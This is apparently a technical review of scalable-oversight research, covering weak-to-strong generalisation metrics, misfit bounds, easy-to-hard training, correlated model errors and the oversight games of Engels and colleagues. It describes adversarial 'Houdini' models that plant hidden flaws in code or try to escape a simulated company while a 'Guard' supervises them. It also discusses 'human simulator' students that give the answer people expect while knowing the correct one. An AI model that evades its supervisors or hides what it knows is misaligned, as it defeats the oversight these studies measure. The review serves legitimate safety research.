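Before reading any arguments, the human debate judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time. The language models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 84.85% and 85.26% of the time, respectively. This difference of about 44 percentage points directly measures a gap between human judges and models. It also shows that the label "weaker model" can be misleading. Both models served as weaker judges in the experiment because a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied the arguments, but they were much more accurate on these questions than the people they stood in for.

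The human and model scores are not fully comparable, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The two models' scores come from runs without this arrangement. Two other groups of participants started at 50.6% and 51.3%, which suggests that 41.3% is somewhat low. The models lead even those groups by more than 33 points, but the experiment doesn't show how large the lead would be over ordinary members of the public, or that the models know more than specialists in these subjects.

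Carro and colleagues chose debaters and judges by their results on general benchmarks. Other debate studies create the gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. This method works with human judges, and the experimenter knows exactly what the judge is missing. But the judge could close the gap in minutes by reading the text. A superhuman system's advantage would also include reasoning and persuasion, and Carro and colleagues argue that a gap based on benchmarks captures more of this. They acknowledge that their measure is also limited.

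### Very different results can have the same PGR

PGR turns three accuracy scores into one number and discards the size of the gap. Suppose one experiment has scores of 60% for the supervisor, 70% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, and another has scores of 90%, 91% and 92%. Both have a PGR of 0.5. But if the student's measured score is half a point too high, the consequences are very different:

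| Supervisor, student, ceiling (%) | PGR | PGR if the student's score is 0.5 points higher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 90, 91, 92 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Errors of this size are normal. On a test of 5,000 independent questions, a score of 91% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which corresponds to 0.2 in PGR in the second experiment. A score of 70% has a larger standard error, about 0.65 points, but in the first experiment an error of that size shifts PGR by only 0.03. The datasets with the narrowest gaps can therefore dominate an average of PGRs over several datasets.

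PGR also doesn't measure how often the student is wrong. The student answers 30% of the questions incorrectly in the first experiment and 9% in the second. For someone who has to rely on the student's answers, this difference probably matters more than the equal PGR.

The choice of scale changes the result too. If a supervisor scores 60%, the student 90% and the ceiling 99%, the student has recovered 30 of 39 percentage points, a PGR of 0.77. The same scores can be converted to ratings in the Elo system, which was developed for chess players, by treating the test as an opponent and each correct answer as a win. Relative to the test, the supervisor is then at about 70 points, the student at 382 and the ceiling at 798, so the PGR is only 0.43. It is lower because going from 90% to 99% eliminates nine out of ten remaining errors, which makes up a larger share of the gap on the Elo scale than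 in percentage points. Neither scale is wrong, so researchers have to choose one before "half the gap" has a definite meaning.

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, everything the strong model knows about the task. This is accurate only if finetuning on correct labels brings out all of the model's existing ability and adds nothing new. If the finetuning brings out too little, the ceiling is too low and PGR is too high. In the first experiment, PGR would be 0.33 instead of 0.5 if the large model could have reached 90% with better training. If the correct labels also teach the model something new, the ceiling is too high for a test of elicitation, and PGR makes the weak supervision look worse than it was.

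The ceiling is only the result of one training run, and the filtered chess students beat theirs. That run requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a task that only a superhuman system can do. PGR can therefore be calculated only for tasks on which someone has already trained the strong model with correct labels.

### Ratings from games against the supervisor

Accuracy tests measure how well the supervisor and student answer questions, but a superhuman system might also try to deceive its supervisor. Engels and colleagues measured the gap in games that include such an adversary. One model, the Guard, acts as the supervisor, and another, the Houdini, tries to defeat the oversight. Each model played both roles against the others. From the win rates the researchers calculated two Elo ratings per model for each game, one for each role. The ratings predict the result of a match as follows:

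Chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini rating − Guard rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Guard is 400 points behind, its chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then related these game ratings to each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a stand-in for general ability. They assumed that the relationship has up to three parts. Game ratings are flat for models with too little general ability to play the game. Above that level they rise in a straight line, then become flat again when more ability brings no benefit, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. In a simple counting game, which models played by writing programs, the ratings followed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

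Four other games resembled oversight more closely. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the most capable model's general rating is 400 points above the first supervisor's.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5 |
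| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4 |

Success generally declines as the gap widens. Debate is only an apparent exception, because its 51.7% success rate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, a random player almost never wins.

The estimates already assume the best number of supervision steps, with each overseen model supervising the next, as in bootstrapping. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Whether adding steps helps depends on which side the game favours. If equally capable models are evenly matched, and each point of general rating adds one point in both roles, a single step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, and both succeed only 6% of the time. If the Guard instead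 has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed 58% of the time.

Greater general ability also helped the two sides unequally. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better supervisors but hardly better adversaries. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the adversary more, because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked as intended. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape detection, so the widening gap in this game reflects programming skill more than skill at deception.

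The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The 14 models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. Engels and colleagues had to assume that the straight lines continue beyond this range, that neither side reaches its upper plateau, that every model lies exactly on the line, and that the steps do not affect one another. In practice, one compromised supervisor could weaken all the steps after it. The models also behaved as adversaries because they were prompted to, and no people served as supervisors.

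Even Chatbot Arena ratings, the measure of general ability, are doubtful for this purpose. They come from people's preferences, and Engels and colleagues suspect that they partly reflect a pleasing style. If two systems are both so capable that voters can't tell which answer is better, the difference between their ratings will no longer measure the difference in their ability.

### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

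In easy-to-hard generalisation, the supervisor is limited by which tasks it can label, not by how many mistakes it makes. Researchers train a model on correctly labelled easy examples and test it on hard ones. This corresponds to a real situation in which a person can reliably check simple work and has to hope that the model will apply what it learned to work that nobody can check.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They finetuned models on puzzles below a cut-off between 800 and 1300 and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or above. The finetuned models did no better on these hard puzzles than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. Finetuning did help on puzzles somewhat harder than the training set, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. It also raised the models' average over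 all puzzles, so a test that mixed all difficulties would have hidden the failure on the hard ones.

Results on written questions have been more encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on science questions, school mathematics and general knowledge. Their measure divides the improvement from easy training data by the improvement from hard training data:

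Supervision gap recovered = (score after easy data − untrained score) / (score after hard data − untrained score)

All three scores come from the hard test. Easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, often with only eight or ten examples in the prompt. The advantage shrank when the training questions were very easy. On college-level science and mathematics, questions for eighth-graders (aged about 13) recovered 74%, while questions for third-graders (aged about 8) recovered 57%.

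Hase and colleagues deliberately measured from the untrained strong model instead of a weak supervisor, as the "recovery" figures in the previous section do. Their measure would have been about zero for OpenAI's hard chess puzzles. But it also divides by a gap, so it is as unstable as PGR when that gap is small.

The researchers attribute the good results to a few easy examples drawing out knowledge the model already has. That could explain the contrast with chess, since answering a college science question may mostly require recalling facts, while a hard chess puzzle requires calculating further ahead. But the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. The practical argument for easy data is stronger, because when 20% of the hard labels and only 10% of the easy ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results even on the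 hard test.

A later study with finer distinctions found much weaker generalisation. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, calculated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the published answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. Their formula works like an Elo match between a model and a question:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

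They sorted each dataset into ten levels, finetuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Finetuning helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and at large distances it sometimes made a model worse. These models had already had instruction training, so they may have had less unused ability for a few examples to bring out than the base model in the 2024 experiments.

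The two studies also define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues compared such measures with their own, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with their measure at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another, and most other values were close to zero. Models can still do worse on average on college questions than on school questions, as Hase and colleagues found, even when the difficulty ranking of individual questions differs greatly between models and people.

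If people and models disagree about which questions are hard, no single number can describe how far a person is behind a model. Such disagreement also affects the choice of training data, because some examples that people can label reliably may be hard for models, and some that people cannot label may be easy for models.

The training method matters as well. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on simple planning problems improved results on more complex ones with every method except plain supervised finetuning, which most weak-to-strong experiments use. The best method was a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good ones. Accuracy still fell with every method as the problems became more complex.

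Whether a model solves problems or judges answers can also make a difference. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) divides the MATH problems by their official difficulty. Models received full solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, models that learned to solve the easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but reward models trained on easy problems could still judge answers to harder ones. A supervisor who can label only easy work may therefore be able to train a useful judge of harder work, even if the same labels would not produce a good solver.

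## When does a student surpass the labels it was trained on?

A student that matched every weak label would score the same as its supervisor. To do better, it has to correct more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student changes 20 of those 100 answers. The student scores 80 if 15 of the changed answers were mistakes and 5 were correct, but 60 if those numbers are reversed. The outcome depends on whether the student can reproduce the supervisor's errors and how easily it learns them compared with the right answers, so the sizes of the two models aren't enough to predict it.

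### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out conditions under which disagreement guarantees an improvement. They study tasks with numerical answers and define error as the squared difference between a prediction and the truth, averaged over all examples. The misfit is the same average, taken between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Under their conditions:

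Student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit (how much the student's predictions differ from its labels) is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A larger misfit guarantees a larger improvement.

For example, suppose two essays both deserve a mark of 5, but the supervisor gives them 6 and 8. The student cannot distinguish the essays in any relevant way, so it has to give them the same mark, and 7 fits the labels best. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the misfit between the student's marks and the supervisor's is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The student's error is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student removes the supervisor's inconsistency because it cannot represent it, but keeps the supervisor's generosity, which it can represent.

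The general proof compares the truth t, the weak labels w and the student's predictions s. It assumes that s is the closest fit to w among all the prediction rules the student could learn, and that t is one of those rules. The set of learnable rules must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rules in the set is also in the set.

1. On every example, w − t = (w − s) + (s − t). Squaring both sides and averaging gives: supervisor's error = misfit + student's error + 2 × average of (w − s)(s − t).
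2. Because the set is convex, it contains every rule on the straight line from s to t.
3. None of those rules can be closer to w than s is, because s is the closest. Moving a tiny step from s towards t therefore cannot reduce the distance to w, which is possible only if the average of (w − s)(s − t) is zero or positive.
4. Dropping that term from the equation in step 1 leaves: supervisor's error ≥ misfit + student's error.

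Mathematicians call s the projection of w onto the set, and the result is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

A student flexible enough to give the two essays any marks would reproduce the supervisor's 6 and 8, so its misfit would be zero and it would gain nothing. The ideal student can represent the truth but not the supervisor's errors, though a larger model may be better at representing both.

### What fails without each assumption

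The same two essays show how the guarantee breaks down. In the table, "bound" is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

| Case | True marks | Weak labels | Student's marks | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 5, 5 | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 4 | 4 |
| The student cannot represent the truth | 6, 8 | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | −1 | 1 |
| The set has a gap: only 5, 5 or 9, 9 is possible | 5, 5 | 7, 8 | 9, 9 | 4 | 16 |
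| The student sees only the second label | 5, 5 | 6, 8 | 8, 8 | 3 | 9 |

In the second case the labels were right, so disagreeing with them only made the student less accurate. The assumption that the student can represent the truth is the most troublesome one for supervising a superhuman model, because nobody can check it without knowing the truth. Charikar and colleagues show that the bound degrades gradually when the assumption is nearly true. If the best rule available to the student has a small error ε, the bound loosens by a term at most proportional to the square root of ε.

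The convexity assumption rules out the third case. The assumption holds if finetuning adjusts only a model's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of features the model already has. OpenAI's main experiments adjusted the whole model, so the theorem does not cover them. But Burns and colleagues found broadly similar results when they froze the models and trained only a linear classifier on top, which makes the simplified theory more relevant to the main experiments.

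The last case is limited data. The theorem assumes the student finds the best fit to the supervisor's behaviour on all possible examples, but a real student sees only a sample. The bound's correction for this shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. The bound also covers only average error on the kind of data the student trained on, so it guarantees nothing about harder or unfamiliar tasks.

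Squared error is poorly suited to most weak-to-strong tasks, which involve choosing between answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a wider family of error measures that includes cross-entropy for classification. They also relax the convexity assumption by letting the student combine the predictions of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

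Without any assumption about projection, misfit says very little. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive the bound that remains:

Student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

With the earlier figures of 0.30 and 0.10, this bound allows an error of up to about 0.75, compared with 0.20 under the stronger assumptions. More disagreement with the supervisor now loosens the bound instead of tightening it. An experimenter who knows only that a student disagrees with its labels cannot tell which bound applies.

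### Misfit in practice

Charikar and colleagues tested their bound on artificial data and on predictions of molecular properties such as solubility. They kept each model's internal features fixed and trained only the last layer, as the theory requires. In most runs, the student's improvement was close to the misfit.

The simple inequality did not always hold exactly. On one molecular dataset, eight weak supervisors of different sizes each trained the same strong model. In all eight cases, the student's true error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17, on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2, so the correction terms were not negligible. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing among the students, because the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error. But calculating it requires correct answers to measure the supervisor's true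 error.

Two further tests show why size is an unreliable guide. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the model with better features supervised the one with worse features, misfit measured how much the student lost. They then restored the original roles but had both models learn their features from 5 practice tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000 each. The smaller network now learned the better features, and the larger one did worse than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to how well a model represents the data internally, not how complex it is.

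### When copying an error is costly

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a different explanation. The student may be able to copy a particular mistake in the labels, but doing so would make it get similar, correctly labeled examples wrong.

Their main example uses a very crude supervisor. It labels a film review as positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. A review that praises a film about a horrible crime gets the wrong label, but a close paraphrase might get the right one. If the student treats paraphrases alike, it cannot copy the error on the original review without also mislabeling the paraphrase.

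A student that only counts words has no such constraint, so it can learn the rule about the two words perfectly and end up exactly as good as the rule. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the output of a pretrained model that represents sentences by their meaning. Both students learn from the same labels, so any difference in gain comes from how they represent the text.

The theory measures how closely the wrongly labelled examples are connected to the correctly labelled ones, a property called expansion. An expansion of 0.85 means, for instance, that any large enough group of reviews the student might get right, say 40% of the correctly labelled ones, has paraphrases among at least 34% of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student always treats paraphrases alike, and some technical conditions hold, then:

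Student's error ≤ disagreement with labels + label error × (1 − 1.5 × expansion)

When expansion is zero, the bound allows for the worst case, in which every disagreement might be a new mistake. Higher expansion tightens the bound. The table gives the results on reviews that had a label, using a somewhat tighter version of the bound and the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Expansion | Wrong labels (%) | Disagreement with labels (%) | Bound (%) | Student's error (%) |
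|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The same student corrected most of its supervisor's errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones, a difference that overall accuracy would not show. The student also did far better than guessing on reviews the supervisor had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

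Disagreement lowers the student's maximum error in the misfit bound but raises it in the expansion bound. Both bounds can be correct because they start from different assumptions, but their opposite results are a good reason not to treat disagreement as a measure of success. Expansion is also hard to establish. Lang and colleagues could only approximate it, using correct labels and automatically generated paraphrases, and their experiments are limited in scope.

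### Errors that more labels cannot remove

Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but a consistent bias does not. In the essay example, adding more marks from the same generous supervisor would never bring the student down from 7 to 5.

One proposed remedy is label refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the supervisor's answers as examples and then writes new, ideally better, answers to train on. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this can remove the remaining error. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as personas it could adopt. The untrained strong model and the desired one share the same concepts and differ only in how often they use each. The supervisor's answers provide some information about the desired mixture but also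 add distortions.

Under these assumptions, plain training on weak labels copies their distortions. Refinement avoids some of them, because the strong model uses the labels only as evidence about which concept the supervisor intends. But the strong model usually still gives some weight to the wrong concepts. Both methods therefore leave an error that unlimited data would not remove.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that reaches the right answer in the limit. It learns the concepts from the strong model, estimates from the weak labels how often each should appear, and matches the two. They tried a simple version on GPT-4o-mini, which had to learn a persona from the answers of smaller models. Training directly on those answers made GPT-4o-mini's own answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while the matching procedure preserved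 accuracy and transferred the persona.

This was a toy task, and the researchers doubt that the procedure would be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. The procedure also works only if the strong model already contains the desired concept and the supervisor's version of it is recognisable. The result still helps interpret PGR because it shows that a shortfall can come from the training method even when the labels contain enough information to close the gap.

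### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

The average error can also hide how confident a student is when it is wrong. Osooli and colleagues looked for student mistakes that the supervisor would be unlikely to catch. Their models chose between two responses to a request, and human preferences determined the correct choice. The researchers counted a student's error as a blind-spot error if the student gave the correct response a probability below 25% while the supervisor gave it a probability between 25% and 75%.

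The supervisors and students were trained either by finetuning on preferred responses or by reinforcement learning from a reward model. The table gives blind-spot errors as a percentage of all the student's errors, on two public datasets.

| Dataset and supervisor's training | Finetuned student | Student trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, finetuning | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 45.7 |
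| HH-RLHF, finetuning | 2.3 | 16.2 |
| HH-RLHF, reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.3 |

The share was higher in all four comparisons when students were trained with reinforcement learning. For those students, it also depended on how the supervisor was trained, but in opposite directions on the two datasets. Across the eight combinations, blind-spot errors closely followed the variance of the student's confidence scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). Removing the extreme 45.7% case lowered the correlation only to 0.89.

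Osooli and colleagues suggest variance as an early warning sign of confident errors, but the two measures are related almost by definition. A student whose scores all stay near 50% has low variance and cannot make a confident error of any kind. The correlation is also based on only eight combinations, all with Llama models, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. They call these errors "blind-spot deception", but they measured misplaced confidence, which isn't evidence of an intention to deceive.

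The results show that a student can depart from its supervisor in a harmful way where the labels give little guidance. Lang and colleagues' student did reasonably well on reviews without labels because its knowledge of language happened to lead it to the right answers. The confidence loss, which strengthens a student's own answers, also depends on the student's knowledge leading it to the right answers.

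### OpenAI's students learned errors late

Theories about the best possible fit don't account for the order in which a model learns things during training. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their students did better because they trained briefly on limited data.

Accuracy during training supports this explanation. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct answers, often rose at first and then fell well before the student had gone through the data once. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising. The students whose accuracy fell were still seeing new examples, so they must have been learning the general pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising training examples, as in ordinary overfitting.

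Stopping training when the student scored highest against the correct answers would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in plain reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. A real supervisor could instead stop when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels, but this was about 10 points worse on the language tasks. The gains of 5 and 15 points may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones.

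The researchers also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. It was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they can share a correct answer on at most 70%, so they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

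Larger students agreed with the supervisor less, especially on the questions it got wrong. This is surprising because all the students trained to match the same labels, and a larger model has more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller ones from limited data, and they cite similar observations in earlier work on training one model to match another. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the best results with this loss, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its training labels.

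Weak training also improved the students more than their answers showed. On some of the language tasks, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read the right answer from a model's final activations. Its accuracy was 72% on the original base models and 78% after those models were finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. The 78% was also clearly better than the accuracy of the weakly trained students' own answers. A student's activations may therefore still contain information about the right answer when its output repeats the supervisor's mistake, but the classifier needed correct labels to find it.

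### Equal accuracy, different errors

To test whether the type of error matters, the OpenAI group altered the weak labels while keeping their accuracy constant. In one set of experiments, the group trained linear classifiers on a single model's activations for SciQ, a collection of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the activations and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's decisions.

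In this case the student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the errors. The researchers then started from the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Trained on these, the student was much more accurate than its labels. As long as most labels are right, random errors are outnumbered by correct answers to similar questions, and the errors have no pattern for the student to learn.

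Human supervisors probably make both kinds of error, so a third experiment is the most informative. The group added random errors to the labels of a supervisor whose own errors the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the original supervisor's accuracy, because it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Another experiment covered several language tasks and compared the supervisor's real errors with artificial ones. The researchers placed the same number of errors on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, or on those where the strong ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied enormously between these versions. Errors on the longest questions form a very easy pattern, and students learned it much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes. With random errors, generalisation often kept improving throughout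 training.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's label and asked for the model's own view. The student could then match every label by copying it from the question. With plain training, average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which had done the most to make students disagree with their supervisors, average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although this method still helped on several individual tasks.

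These experiments are strong evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how useful a supervisor is. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) therefore treats the choice of a weak supervisor as a question of what the student will inherit from it. The experiments also limit what we can infer about human supervisors from any PGR measured with a small model as supervisor, even if the humans are as accurate as the model.

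### Would a superhuman model copy people?

If future models predict people as well as Burns and colleagues expect, a student could copy human errors much more easily than the errors of a small model. Suppose people label 80% of a set of questions correctly. A student that always gives the true answer matches 80% of the labels, but one that predicts what a person would say could match all of them, so training on the labels favours the second student. Because that student can represent human judgement exactly, its closest fit to the labels has a misfit of zero, and the misfit bound guarantees no improvement.

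Alignment researchers call a model that learns to predict the answer a human would give a human simulator. Such a model may know the correct answer and still give the human one. If models trained on human labels learn to do this, experiments with small supervisors overestimate how well human supervision would work, and the error could grow as models get better at predicting people.

The experiment that included the verdict in the question shows how serious this could be, but it overstates how easy imitation would be in practice. A superhuman model would usually have to predict what its supervisor would say, and it would sometimes be wrong. It also matters how hard predicting people is compared with finding the truth. A student might learn to give correct answers first, as OpenAI's students often did, and finish training before it learned the human errors.

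Larger students copy fewer errors, which seems to count against the worry. This may be because larger models have a firmer grasp of the right answers, in which case the trend could continue with human supervisors. But it may instead be because small models' mistakes are increasingly unfamiliar to larger models, and then human labels could reverse the trend. OpenAI's main experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the supervisor was always a smaller model from the same family.

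An experiment with human labels could test whether students that are better at predicting people's answers also copy more of their mistakes. Researchers would need questions with known answers on which people make predictable mistakes, such as common misconceptions, and a series of students of increasing size. They would measure how well each student can predict people's answers when asked to, then train it on the human labels and count how many of the mistakes it copies. There would be much less reason for concern about this copying if the students that predicted people best copied no more mistakes than the others, even after longer training. Evidence that human mistakes are mostly random slips would also reduce the concern, since students easily avoid copying those. Showing that many labellers make independent errors would not be enough if they also share a few misconceptions.

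People supervising a superhuman model could not count copied errors, because they would not know which answers were wrong. They could still measure how often the model agrees with them on questions it has not trained on. Agreement close to 100% would be a clear sign of imitation. Lower agreement would be harder to interpret, because the model could be correcting their mistakes or adding its own.

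## Do small models make the mistakes that humans make?

Whether a student model copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on the pattern of those mistakes as well as how many there are. A small model is therefore a good stand-in for a person only if it makes similar mistakes. Researchers can check this by giving people and models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers. Most researchers who have made this comparison work in education, psychology or linguistics and were studying other questions, so their results are only indirect evidence.

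### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

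Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so they would agree on 68. If they agree on 84 instead, they share 12 of their 20 mistakes, and their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance. Two models that are each right on only 60 questions would agree on 52 by chance, so the same 84 agreements would give them a similarity of 0.67.

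The full measure, called CAPA, counts two models as disagreeing if they choose different wrong answers. It also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so a model that rates an answer at 51% is not treated as the opposite of one that rates it at 49%.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two difficult multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend using a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also reports more overlap between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, as the supervisor and student in OpenAI's experiments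 did.

### A supervisor teaches more when it errs differently

Goel and colleagues tested whether this overlap affects weak-to-strong training. They measured the similarity between each supervisor and its untrained student, then compared it with how much the student improved. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the correlation was −0.85, with students gaining most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's.

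Much of this correlation comes from accuracy. A supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student tends to give different answers, and the student can also learn more from it. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, and the share of the variation that similarity accounts for (the square of the correlation) fell from about 72% to 12%. The remaining effect is real but modest, and it does not prove that different mistakes cause the larger gains. Testing that would require making a model less similar to another without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

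One reason to expect a causal link is that the supervisor knows things the student does not. The table gives average accuracies over all pairs and tasks.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3 |
| Either the ceiling model or the supervisor is right | 89.2 |

The last row is the score a student would get if it answered correctly whenever either the ceiling model or the supervisor did. The student would have to pick the right answer every time only one of them had it, so 89.2% is an upper limit more than a realistic target. These averages give a PGR of 46% against the usual ceiling and 33% against this higher one.

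Some evidence suggests that students acquire knowledge from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to the supervisor's knowledge, but some of those correct answers were probably luck, because the questions were yes-or-no and two training runs of one model can differ on borderline cases. On questions that only the ceiling model got right, the students scored 71.9%, which suggests that elicitation accounted for most of their improvement.

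If a supervisor and its student make the same mistake, training the student on the supervisor's wrong labels will reinforce the mistake, not correct it. A person who doesn't make that mistake would supply the right label, so experiments with small models may underestimate human supervisors. But people also make mistakes that the student would not make by itself, and experiments with small models reveal little about whether the student would copy them.

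Models also give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark open-ended answers from 39 models without an answer key, and found this effect even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A human marker might catch errors that a small model from the student's own family would accept.

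### People and models on the same puzzles

Goel and colleagues compared models only with one another, so their results cannot show how far people's mistakes differ from models' mistakes. The most detailed comparison with people comes from LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They used ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The human answers came from an existing dataset with over 1,700 participants. The model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three settings for how long it reasons.

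Because the solver draws the answer instead of choosing from a list, each wrong grid reveals a lot about what went wrong. The researchers started from a program that solves the puzzle and had a language model propose small changes to it. They kept only the changed programs that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found such programs for about half of the human errors they analysed and for 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and setting.

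The reconstructed rules of both people and models tended to be simpler than the correct one, and some did not fit every example. The most common error for both was relying on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, which is correct in the first two examples but wrong in the third.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations in the reconstructed programs. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was the human's 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models more often inserted unnecessary arithmetic, while people more often left out a drawing or recolouring step. The table shows how the result depends on the model's accuracy.

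| Solver | Puzzles solved (%) | Errors correctly told apart from human ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81 | 58–61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, long reasoning | 72 | 57–63 |
| People, first attempt | 60 | – |
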